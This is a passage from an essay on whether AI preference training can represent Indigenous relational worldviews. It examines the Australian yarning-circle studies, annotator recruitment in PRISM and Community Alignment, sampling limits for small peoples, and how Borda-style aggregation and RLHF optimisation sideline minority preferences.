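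Maitra's 2020 paper on value alignment draws on Lakota and Hawaiian traditions to address another worry, that people may lose control of very capable AI. Maitra argues that trying to give such AI human values may not be enough to prevent this, and that traditions with well-developed ways of relating to non-humans could help people live alongside it. Maitra may be right, but this is also the kind of borrowing that Watts distrusts, in which Indigenous thought becomes a resource for solving somebody else's problem.

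The most direct evidence about what Indigenous people think of AI in daily life comes from Australia. *Relational Futures* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) reports on an Indigenous-led study in which 36 people answered an online survey and 22 took part in yarning circles, an Indigenous form of group conversation. *Been briefed* (Bledsoe, 2026) summarises the results. Participants used AI a good deal, but their confidence in it was mixed and tended to be low. They worried about biased decisions in health, policing and child protection, and about AI companions that simulate a relationship without its obligations. They also saw possible benefits, such as help with reviving languages.

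In *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (2026), Carlson and Worrell report a reaction that bears closely on whether a model could represent a relational outlook. They showed participants a picture of an "AI Elder" and asked whether something like it could be useful, for example to people who wanted to reconnect with their culture. They describe the reaction as blunt. Participants wanted to know who the Elder would speak for and who it would answer to. The researchers conclude that Elders do more than hold knowledge, that people trust them because of their relationships and their accountability to a community over time, and that an AI cannot carry such obligations.

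The objection would stand even if the AI Elder never made a mistake. Better training data would not resolve it, because a model that gave the same advice as a respected Elder on every question tested would still not be related to anyone in the community.

With 58 participants at most, the study cannot show how common this view is among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and the article gives no count of those who rejected the Elder. The authors present the findings as initial, but the findings give a good idea of why people object, which a larger survey with fixed answers might have missed. Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) recommends clear limits on AI in care and relational contexts, so that humans remain accountable there.

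This view and the proposal to make kin with machines both start from relationships. The proposal includes AI in them and this view excludes it, but the two mostly address different questions. Lewis and his co-authors ask how people should treat machines, while the participants in Australia were asking whether a machine may speak with authority. These positions can be compatible, just as a family can owe a baby care without letting it speak for the household. They do conflict over reciprocity. If kinship requires that each side can hold the other to its obligations, a machine that cannot carry any is at best a very unusual kind of kin.

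A similar tension arises over whether to encode Indigenous protocols as rules. More than forty researchers, practitioners, community members and allies met in Sydney in January 2025 to imagine AI ten years on. In *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique*, whose signatories include Carlson and Worrell, Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) report their hope that developers will encode these protocols as rules within AI systems. Yet Graham reprints a finding by the Australian Law Reform Commission that Aboriginal customary law does not reduce to a set of rules. Both can be right if the encoded rules have a limited purpose. For example, a rule can stop a model from reproducing a restricted story without encoding the reasons for the restriction.

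Some people do not want to take part at all. Barrowcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are suspicious of AI or oppose it, but also point to the risk that people who stay out could lose the chance to shape it. Others object to AI's physical infrastructure. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* describes work by Sebastián Lehuedé of King's College London on resistance to this infrastructure in Chile, where turning water, air and earth into inputs for computing conflicts with the values of Lickan Antay communities. A person with that view may care less about what the assistant says about the river than about how much water its data centre uses.

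### What a faithful method would need

Under these accounts, a developer who claims only to have counted what 100 annotators clicked has very few obligations, but one who claims that a system represents them has more. The accounts would require the following, stated as premises.

1. The method can treat land, waters and ancestors as parties to whom people owe duties, and does not have to convert them into things that people care about.
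2. The method can describe how well someone's life goes through her relations to kin and place, without first working out her welfare as a separate individual.
3. The method can tell a statement about what exists or what happened from a statement about what somebody wants.
4. The method keeps track of who is speaking, and of what gives that person standing on this particular matter.
5. The method has room for judgments that a group reaches together and over time, as well as for separate individual ones.
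6. The method can mark some obligations as ones that no vote can cancel.
7. The method ties each claim to the people and place it came from.
8. The method accepts silence and refusal as answers, including the answer that a machine should not deal with the matter at all.

No author here holds all eight premises. The first comes from Graham, Watts and the Whanganui settlement, and Metz would find it hard to accept for a river. The sixth is Graham's, and Gyekye would have reason to resist it because he wanted people to be able to criticise communal rules. A method that failed the sixth premise would therefore misrepresent Graham's view but might represent Gyekye's accurately. The eighth comes mostly from the Australian participants and from Craig's point about restricted knowledge.

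The premises are also conditional. They describe what representing an outlook would involve, so someone who thinks rivers have no thoughts or claims can accept them without changing her mind.

### One doctrine from many traditions

Any summary of relational thought can be criticised for reducing living traditions, whose members disagree and change their minds, to a single doctrine. Such a summary can imply that a people has a fixed nature, an assumption critics call essentialism. Some primary sources are open to the same criticism. Graham, for example, writes about Aboriginal people across the whole continent and says that their kinship system never changes, however Western and urban they become. Barrowcliffe and colleagues point out that there are hundreds of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Countries, cultures and languages.

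The history of ubuntu strengthens the objection. In a 2011 article, Christian Gade found that the word has appeared in print since at least 1846. Before 1950 writers always defined it as a human quality, and only later as a philosophy or an ethic. Writers first used the proverb about being a person through other persons, which now opens almost every account, to explain ubuntu between 1993 and 1995, as apartheid ended. Gade's findings suggest that the compact doctrine AI ethicists quote is more recent than it sounds, though they do not show that the idea itself was a recent invention, since people may have lived by it for centuries without writing it down. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in 2013 that ubuntu had reached its end as an ethical theory, and Metz published a defence the following year.

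Indigenous experts make the same complaint about work on AI. In a Mongabay article, Karaitiana Taiuru, a New Zealand expert on Indigenous data, criticises a study that drew on the Māori value of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and the Navajo philosophy of *hózhó*, or balance and harmony. Taiuru objects that the study treats the two as equivalent units under a generic heading of Indigenous knowledge, which loses their specific content. The study itself describes its proposals as theoretical until communities validate or criticise them. In the same article, the Navajo activist Nicole Horseherder says that even among her own people, those in high desert and those in river valleys have their own local knowledge.

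Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa's first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026) reports the concern of Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, a Māori author on AI governance, that large AI companies are reducing each iwi's own dialect to one standard Māori.

The simplest reply to the charge of essentialism is that these writers never claimed uniformity. Graham says that the details of Aboriginal metaphysics varied widely with the physical environment. More recently, in *The law of obligation, Aboriginal ethics*, Graham (2023) presents the question of what happens to the self when someone leaves one world for another as less about fixed identity than about states of being. Watts warns that her diagram of Indigenous thought is not a universal model, and she denies that recovering that thought means going backwards, since there is no static place to return to. These accounts also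 imply that teachings will vary from place to place, because they treat the land as the teacher.

Watts also argues that Western scholars became wary of claims about essential natures because their predecessors had used such claims to justify racism. She sees no reason why Indigenous peoples should inherit that mistake, or give up an essential tie between land and the feminine because of it. She is right that the crimes of scientific racism do not refute every claim about what a people essentially is. But her reply offers little to an Anishnaabe woman who rejects the tie. Watts explains the loss of communication with land as damage done by colonisation, which makes it easy to treat such a woman as someone who has stopped hearing the land when she may simply disagree.

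The Métis anthropologist Zoe Todd, in *An Indigenous Feminist's Take On The Ontological Turn*, cites Watts for the point that outsiders flatten Indigenous thought when they use it with no Indigenous people present to hold them to account. This suggests that the charge of essentialism is most serious for a pooled label, such as an "Indigenous values" score in a reward model, because nobody in particular can correct it. It is less serious for a claim that carries its author's name, since readers can see who disagrees with her. But keeping the names attached requires many annotators. Australia alone has several hundred Indigenous Countries, so even a sample of only ten people from each would require several thousand.

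## Who gives the feedback and which answers they are shown

The first preference datasets came from small groups of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the demographic details that five early projects published. For a widely used Anthropic dataset from 2022, 28 US-based contractors gave more than 80 percent of the feedback. None of them was Native American, and neither was any of the 19 InstructGPT annotators (out of 40) who answered OpenAI's demographic survey. An earlier OpenAI project on summarisation had two Native Americans among its 21 respondents, a much higher share than in the US population. But two people cannot tell a developer much about what Native Americans think, since the United States recognises more than 570 tribes.

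### PRISM

In late 2023 Kirk and colleagues set out to collect judgments from a wider range of people and to record who gave each one. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants first answered questions about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. Most then held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

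The resulting dataset, PRISM, contains 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a profile of the person who rated it. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it for experiments with personalised models because few other datasets have the features such work needs.

People from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects but disagreed about the answers. In one cluster of conversations, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists, but their preferences differed. The ranking of models also depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what all 1,500 participants had written about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single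 value. On most points, then, no view in PRISM has a majority, at least among the views people think to mention in 40 words.

Indigenous participants are a much smaller minority. The researchers classified eight of the 1,500 participants as Indigenous or First Peoples, based on how participants described their own ethnicity. That is fewer than one would expect, since PRISM includes 64 people born in New Zealand, where roughly one adult in seven is Māori, and a random draw of that size there would have produced about nine. Some Indigenous participants may be among the 68 people classified as mixed. For parts of their analysis, the researchers grouped the eight with Middle Eastern and Arab participants as "Other", a category they acknowledge has little real-world meaning.

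Recruitment explains some of the gaps in PRISM's sample. Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99 percent of the text in PRISM is English. Prolific, the recruitment platform, also had very uneven coverage. All 6,584 of its eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, so no selection from them could have represented the whole continent.

### What a random sample says about 1 percent of a population

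Even perfect recruitment would yield few members of a small minority. If a developer randomly samples 1,500 people from a country where a minority makes up 1 percent of the population, the sample will include 15 members of that minority on average. There is about a 7 percent chance that it will include fewer than ten.

Now suppose that the developer does get 15, and wants to know what share of that people prefers answer B. The margin of error, at the usual 95 percent level and in the worst case, is:

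1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.25

A survey of 1,500 people would include about 15 from a group that makes up 1 percent of the country. The margin of error for those 15 is about 25 percentage points, so if nine of them choose B, the true share could be anywhere from about 35 to 85 percent. The margin for the whole sample is 2.5 points. A survey can therefore measure a country well and still show almost nothing about a group this small.

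| Members of the people in the sample | Margin of error | Random sample needed to expect that many |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 points | 800 |
| 15 | 25 points | 1,500 |
| 96 | 10 points | 9,600 |
| 384 | 5 points | 38,400 |

(The formula is only a rough guide in the first two rows, because it works poorly for very small groups.)

The people in the river case may make up much less than 1 percent of the population. A group of 5,000 in a country of 25 million is 0.02 percent, and about three in four random samples of 1,500 people would include none of them.

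### What oversampling and reweighting repair

The standard remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population would call for. If the developer recruits 300 members of the group and 1,200 other people, the margin of error for the group falls to just under 6 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes.

The group now casts 20 percent of the votes but makes up only 1 percent of the population. To correct for this, the developer can reweight the data, counting each member's vote as 0.05 of a vote and everyone else's as about 1.24. If 80 percent of the group and 5 percent of everyone else prefer B, reweighting lowers the support for B from 20 percent to just under 6 percent.

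So oversampling gives the developer a much better idea of what the group prefers, but after reweighting it doesn't increase the group's influence on a pooled score. If the developer skips the reweighting, the group in this example would have about 25 times as much influence, relative to its population, as everyone else. That may be justified, but only by an argument about fairness.

Reweighting is less useful without oversampling, and it cannot help at all if nobody from a group takes part. If only eight members take part where the developer expected 15, counting each of them almost twice restores the group's share of the vote. But the developer still has only eight opinions, and one person changing their mind would move the group's figure by 12.5 percentage points.

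These calculations also treat the 15 as members of one people. Suppose they come from five peoples of equal size, with three expected from each. The chance that at least one of the five has nobody in the sample is then about 23 percent. With 300 recruits, the developer would have 60 from each people and a margin of about 13 points for each. The pooled figure would be more precise but could still mislead. If 90 percent of members prefer B in three of the peoples and 10 percent do in the other two, the pooled figure is 58 percent, which describes none of the five. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note the same trade-off in surveys generally, where finer groups give more specific information only with enough respondents.

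A larger sample doesn't correct for who is willing to take part. Members of a minority group who speak fluent English, have an account on a survey website and want to rate chatbots may think differently from members who don't. If so, 300 of them would be unrepresentative in the same way as 15.

Some researchers recruit participants to cover a range of groups rather than to match each group's share of the population. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected 20 Malaysians to include Malay, Chinese and Indian participants and people from Indigenous groups of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. They took their prompt topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. With 20 people they could not estimate how common any view is in Malaysia, and they didn't try to. But a small sample chosen this way can reveal a view that a random sample of 1,500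 may miss.

### Does the choice of raters change the result?

Kirk and colleagues tested this with PRISM's US sample, which they had matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. They drew a random panel of 100 participants and supposed that everyone would be given the model the panel rated highest. They then used other participants' ratings to estimate how satisfied various groups would be with it. They repeated this many times, and compared panels drawn from the whole sample with panels of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

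Drawing all the raters from one group tended to make people outside it worse off. All-white panels appeared to choose models that gave the population higher average satisfaction than the models mixed panels chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who judged panels by average satisfaction would therefore have chosen the all-white one. The sample had only about 300 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain. This pattern can arise without ill will, because an average mostly reflects the largest group.

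No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. When the most popular model appeared among the opening answers, it was the participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time.

The raters in that exercise chose among existing models, so it doesn't show what happens when their judgments train a new one. Ali and colleagues addressed this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2026). According to Chua and colleagues' summary of the findings, the trained model's behaviour can change with the demographic composition of the rater pool, the rating scale, how the developer handles disagreement and the optimisation method. A developer could therefore recruit a well-balanced pool and lose much of the benefit at a later step.

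### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, the largest openly available dataset of this kind, which comes mainly from researchers at Meta. After two rounds of collection in 2025, it held 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose the best of four answers and explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons. The researchers told them to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divided on the same question.

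Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about how hard recruitment was. They asked a data-labelling company for annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 69 percent of annotators were men. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and staff had to check the explanations. The researchers warn that people in regions where nobody speaks English may be unrepresented. Official data on ethnicity is limited or missing in France, Italy and India, so the researchers used indicators such as language and immigration status instead.

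They then selected a subset of 2,215 people, balanced to match national figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't also balance it for education. Almost every category is within 5 percent of its target. If that means percentage points, as seems likely, a group that makes up 1 percent of a country could be missing and the subset would still be within the margin.

Even an exact match to the population would do little to represent Indigenous Brazilians. They made up about 0.8 percent of Brazil's population in the 2022 census, so the subset's 575 Brazilians would include about five Indigenous people to represent more than 300 peoples.

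The researchers also narrowed the prompts that many annotators would share, telling a language model to avoid politics, human rights, civil rights and several other sensitive subjects. This would probably have excluded a request for help with a submission on a dam. Annotators could raise such subjects in prompts they wrote themselves, but usually only one person would then judge the answers.

### An answer that nobody can choose

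In the river case, the developer happened to have answer B to show. If the model that writes the candidate answers never produces one like B, nobody can vote for it.

This second filter can be strong. Suppose a model gives an answer like B once in every 100 tries. If the developer samples four answers independently, the chance that at least one resembles B is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 percent. If members of the river's people cast 1 percent of the votes, then in about 4 of every 10,000 comparisons, the voter is a member and sees an answer like B. A dataset as large as Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons, would contain about 92 of these if it were collected this way.

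In the remaining comparisons, the member still has to choose, so her vote counts in favour of whichever answer she finds least bad.

To find out how much variety models offer, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey separate from the dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with a difficult conversation, and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's ordinary answer. For most requests, the other three varied along one of two scales that political scientists use to compare values across countries. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy and participation.

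The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, place the answers on these scales. People in every country were spread widely around the middle. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner that combines secular and self-expression values. By the researchers' measure, the models matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

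The contrast in spread is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each person made only a handful of choices on each scale, so chance alone would spread out the human scores, while the researchers averaged each model's score over all the prompts. But chance does not explain why the models were all off-centre in the same direction. The finding also depends on language, since some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

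When the researchers drew four answers from one model, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average, and at least one survival answer 30 percent. Changing the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words had no consistent effect, because a model can vary its wording without changing the values it expresses. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in PRISM. Developers had already trained the 21 models to particular norms, so participants could not show how they would have reacted to a wider range of behaviour.

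### Asking for answers that differ

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four answers independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The average share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 percent. Community Alignment uses this method.

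They also tested whether the change affects what a model can learn. They took prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o pick the candidate answer that better fitted a given value, and trained Llama models on those choices. The same judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, so a score of 50 percent would mean no change. For traditional values and the smaller Llama model, direct preference optimisation reached 49 percent with independent answers from one model, 56 percent with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and 81 percent with the deliberately varied answers from one model.

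GPT-4o made all the choices in the experiment, so the results aren't evidence of what people prefer. They do show that when the candidate answers are too alike, the model learns hardly anything, even from a perfectly consistent voter. Recruiting more members of a minority won't help much in that case.

Whether this remedy helps the river's people depends on which kinds of diversity the model produces. A request for "diverse values" may produce one answer that favours jobs, another that favours heritage and another that favours wildlife, all of which treat the river as an object. Haghighi and colleagues got relational answers only by hinting at them, and a general request for diversity contains no such hint. The two scales that Zhang and colleagues used to measure success also don't measure views about what a river is, so an improvement on them is weak evidence about answers like B.

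More directly, researchers can let people write the missing answer. In an exploratory study with about 200 participants per country, Zhang and colleagues invited people to describe an alternative when none of the answers suited them, and had them write their preferred answers to four further prompts. The researchers used the replies to decide which values to study in the larger survey. In such a study, someone from the river's people could have written answer B herself, though writing takes longer than clicking.

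A developer can at least let annotators signal that an acceptable answer is missing. In the Malaysian study, participants judged each of three answers separately as acceptable or not, so they could reject all three. The researchers wanted the answers to represent agreement, disagreement and a balanced position, but report that the models didn't always produce that range. When annotators can reject the whole set, the developer learns of such a failure instead of recording a vote for the least bad answer.

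### Can a language model stand in for the missing people?

Members of small peoples are hard to reach, so developers may be tempted to have a language model answer as if it belonged to the missing group. They already do a crude version of this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point to a principle in Anthropic's original Constitutional AI work under which a model chose the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. The model had to treat most of humanity as a single audience and imagine its reaction.

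The main evidence against such substitutes comes from a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson. They compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities and found two recurrent faults. The first was misportrayal, where a model asked to speak as a member of a group often sounded more like an outsider describing that group. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which seldom identifies its writers, so much of what a model associates with a group's name is what other people wrote about it. The second was flattening, where simulated members of a group resembled each other more than real members do. Training a model to predict the most likely text encourages this because it favours typical replies over unusual ones.

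Their models are several generations old, and newer ones may imitate people better. Both causes would still be strongest for a small people when outsiders have written most of the available text about them. The loss of variety is especially serious here because a developer would most need to learn about disagreement within a people before treating any one answer as that people's view.

Kirk and colleagues found a small example of the same problem when they used GPT-4 Turbo to sort PRISM participants' descriptions of their own ethnicity. The model labelled people who had written "American" as white. The researchers corrected the labels by hand, and cite the episode as a reason for caution about replacing human annotators with models.

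Simulation also creates a false impression of precision. If a developer simulates 1,000 members of the river's people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But that margin covers only random variation in the model's answers, and the developer has learned nothing new about the people themselves.

Checking the simulation requires real answers from the group being simulated. Matching the population as a whole isn't enough. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of equal size prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures will still give the correct overall figure of 50 percent. With only 15 real members to compare against, a developer could miss a 20-point error in the simulation. Developers therefore can't reliably tell whether simulation works for the groups where it would save the most effort.

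Language models have safer uses in this process, such as helping to sort what real people have written. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale labelled the values in PRISM participants' statements, a model agreed with the first human coder about as well as a second human coder did, although agreement was only moderate in both cases. A model can also draft unusual candidate answers, including ones that treat a river as kin. If a draft gets a people's beliefs wrong, a member of that people can reject it, provided that the developer has recruited one and lets her reject all the answers shown.

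## What happens to outvoted preferences when feedback is combined

Suppose a developer has solved the problems of recruitment, so that the annotators are a fair sample, see an answer like B, and all rank the same set of answers. In the river case, ninety still choose A and ten choose B. What happens to the ten's preference then depends on how the developer combines the votes. Much of the relevant theory comes from the study of elections.

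### Pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but that the developer does not give to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Because the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, it has to give one score to an answer that people disagree about.

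If the developer compares every pair of answers equally often, collects unlimited comparisons and lets the reward model give each answer any score, the scores will provably rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against each of the other answers.

The reason is fairly simple, and Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give a short proof. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted votes add up to its actual votes. For any answer a:

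Σ P(a over b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over every other answer b

The left side adds up the vote shares that a won. The right side adds up the shares that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the scores, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If the left side were larger, the developer could improve the fit by raising a's score, and if it were smaller, by lowering it. If a's score is higher than c's, the formula predicts that a beats c and does better than c against every rival they share. So a's right side is larger than c's, and its left side must be larger too. Dividing the left side by the number of rivals gives the Borda count.

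With two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, but with three it may not. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of the vote against each rival, for an average of 0.6. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to B.

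Whether a minority's preferred answer wins can therefore depend on which other answers are in the comparison. In the river case, suppose the developer adds nine clumsier versions of answer B. Everyone prefers the original B to these, the ninety prefer A to all ten versions, and the ten prefer all ten versions to A. A's count stays at 0.90, but B's rises from 0.10 to 0.91, so B now leads even though nobody's preferences have changed.

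Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that direct preference optimisation has the same weakness. To check how often it would matter in practice, they used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups of Americans valued each option, and varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top option changed for 136. Collecting more data would not help, because the ranking depends on the mix of options even with unlimited data.

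The Borda count can also favour answers that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but the medium summary wins because it never comes last. Such a compromise may be harmless for summaries, but in the river case it might be an answer that avoids saying what the river is.

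### Votes lose the strength of feeling

Suppose each of the ninety values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, so they hardly mind which one the assistant gives. Each of the ten values B at 1 and A at −10, because A weighs an ancestor against jobs. (The numbers assume that different people's feelings fit on one scale, which is itself open to dispute.) The average values are:

- Answer A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1
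- Answer B: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91

B is much better on average, but if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins by nine to one.

In a more everyday example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These wealthier customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most customers but may leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

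They also show that the Borda count replaces the value a person puts on an answer with that answer's percentile in her own ranking, and then averages the percentiles. A person who finds an answer slightly worse than the rest and a person who finds it abhorrent both rank it last, so they have the same effect on its score. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think this is always a fault, since a system that gave extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous if a small group had extreme and harmful ones. That concern is separate from whether a majority is entitled to prevail over people who care more.

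A better way of fitting the same votes would not recover the average values. In a different population, the ninety might value A at 1 and B at −10, while the ten value A at 0.9 and B at 1. The vote is again 90 to 10, but now A is better on average, by 0.99 to −8.9. Any method that uses only the votes must give the same result for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this, which holds even with unlimited comparisons.

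### How much can be lost

These examples assume that people always vote for the answer they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who barely care choose almost at random, so the vote count partly reflects how strongly people feel. If each annotator follows this model with her own values as the scores, each of the ninety picks A only 52.5 percent of the time, while the ten almost always pick B. B would then win about 53 percent of the vote.

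However, the ten can never contribute more than 10 percent of the vote, however strongly they feel. If the ninety valued B at 0 instead of 0.9, they would pick A 73 percent of the time, and A would win with about 66 percent of the total vote. B would still be slightly better on average, with a mean value of 0.1 compared with −0.1 for A.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how far a method for combining feedback can fall short. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. Values run from 0 to 1, and β (which is separate from the penalty weight λ) describes how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 10, people pick the answer they value more 99.995 percent of the time if they value one at 1 and the other at 0, but only 73 percent of the time if the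 values differ by 0.1.

If each person supplies a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 10 this is about 5. The proof uses a small minority with strong feelings. Suppose just under 5 percent of people value answer B at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values B at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference then exactly balances the majority's weak one, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. On average, B is worth about five times as much as any other answer, but the developer has no way to identify it.

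Standard training can do worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion for large β is between about β and about β²/4, an upper bound of about 25 at β = 10. With a limit on drifting, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In Gölz and colleagues' example of this, the trained model gives an answer that only a tiny minority likes, so distortion is not always at the expense of minorities.

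Nash learning from human feedback, a newer alternative, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in this setting. The developer looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. If 90 people prefer answer A and ten prefer answer B, that mix is A every time, so the method would not help the ten. All of these results describe the worst possible population, so they do not show how much value a typical dataset loses.

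### Optimisation turns a lead into a monopoly

The developer next trains the assistant to earn high scores. If the starting model is neutral between the two answers, this raises A's odds above the vote's 9 to 1 whenever the penalty weight λ is below 1. With no penalty, even a 51 to 49 split would make the model give the majority's answer every time, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

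Setting λ to 1 does not solve the problem, because the starting model is rarely neutral. For the river vote, the general formula is:

odds of A over B = starting odds × 9^(1/λ)

If the starting model favours A by 99 to 1, training at λ = 1 raises the odds to 891 to 1. The ten who prefer B cast a tenth of the votes, but the model gives their answer only about once in 900 responses. If the starting model favoured B by 9 to 1, the same training would make the two answers equally likely.

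Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the starting model almost never gives one of the answers. Training then leaves the probability of that answer close to zero, even if the reward model reflects everyone's votes perfectly. Small peoples are especially vulnerable to this because the starting model has learned from very little of their writing.

The researchers tested whether the conditions for collapse occur in practice, using two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and pairs of responses to the same prompts. The starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's implied preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length explains much of this, because a text's probability shrinks with every word. This weakens the finding as evidence about moral outlooks, since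 two responses of different lengths may express the same view, and a model can express one view in many different texts.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. In theory, if 90 percent of raters prefer answer A and 10 percent prefer B, the model then produces A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. When they applied the method to every possible text, OPT-1.3B produced gibberish, because most strings of words are meaningless and the method gave them some probability. They therefore limited it to texts that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. But answers that are very unlikely under the starting model still get the usual penalty, and B might be one of them.

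### Averaging people's weights instead of their votes

A developer could instead learn what each person cares about and average that. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. Their method describes each outcome with a list of numbers, such as how many pedestrians die, and each person with a list of weights, called a preference vector. To score an outcome for a person, it multiplies each number by that person's weight for it and adds the results. The car would use the average of everyone's vectors.

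Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority would get its way under this scheme. They assumed two groups, each of which agrees internally, with preference vectors of equal length. They also assumed that the difference between the two outcomes in a dilemma is equally likely to point in any direction. The result then follows from geometry:

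1. A group's choice between two outcomes depends only on which side of a line the difference between them falls. The line runs at right angles to the group's vector.
2. If the two groups' vectors stand at an angle φ, their lines do too, so the groups disagree on a fraction φ/180° of all dilemmas.
3. The average vector lies between the two. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average stands at an angle ψ from the majority's vector, where tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).
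4. The average departs from the majority's view in ψ/180° of dilemmas, and all of these are disputes that the minority wins. The minority therefore wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputes.

For a minority of 20 percent, the formula gives:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% |

A minority that makes up a fifth of the population wins less than a fifth of its disputes with the majority, and its share shrinks the more deeply it disagrees. This happens because only the direction of the average preference vector matters. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's mostly shortens the majority's and barely changes its direction.

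These percentages don't apply to chatbots, because a reward model is not an average of people's vectors. But they show that a minority can lose out even when the developer knows everyone's weights. Strength of feeling is lost here too, since a group that cares ten times as much still has a vector of the same length.

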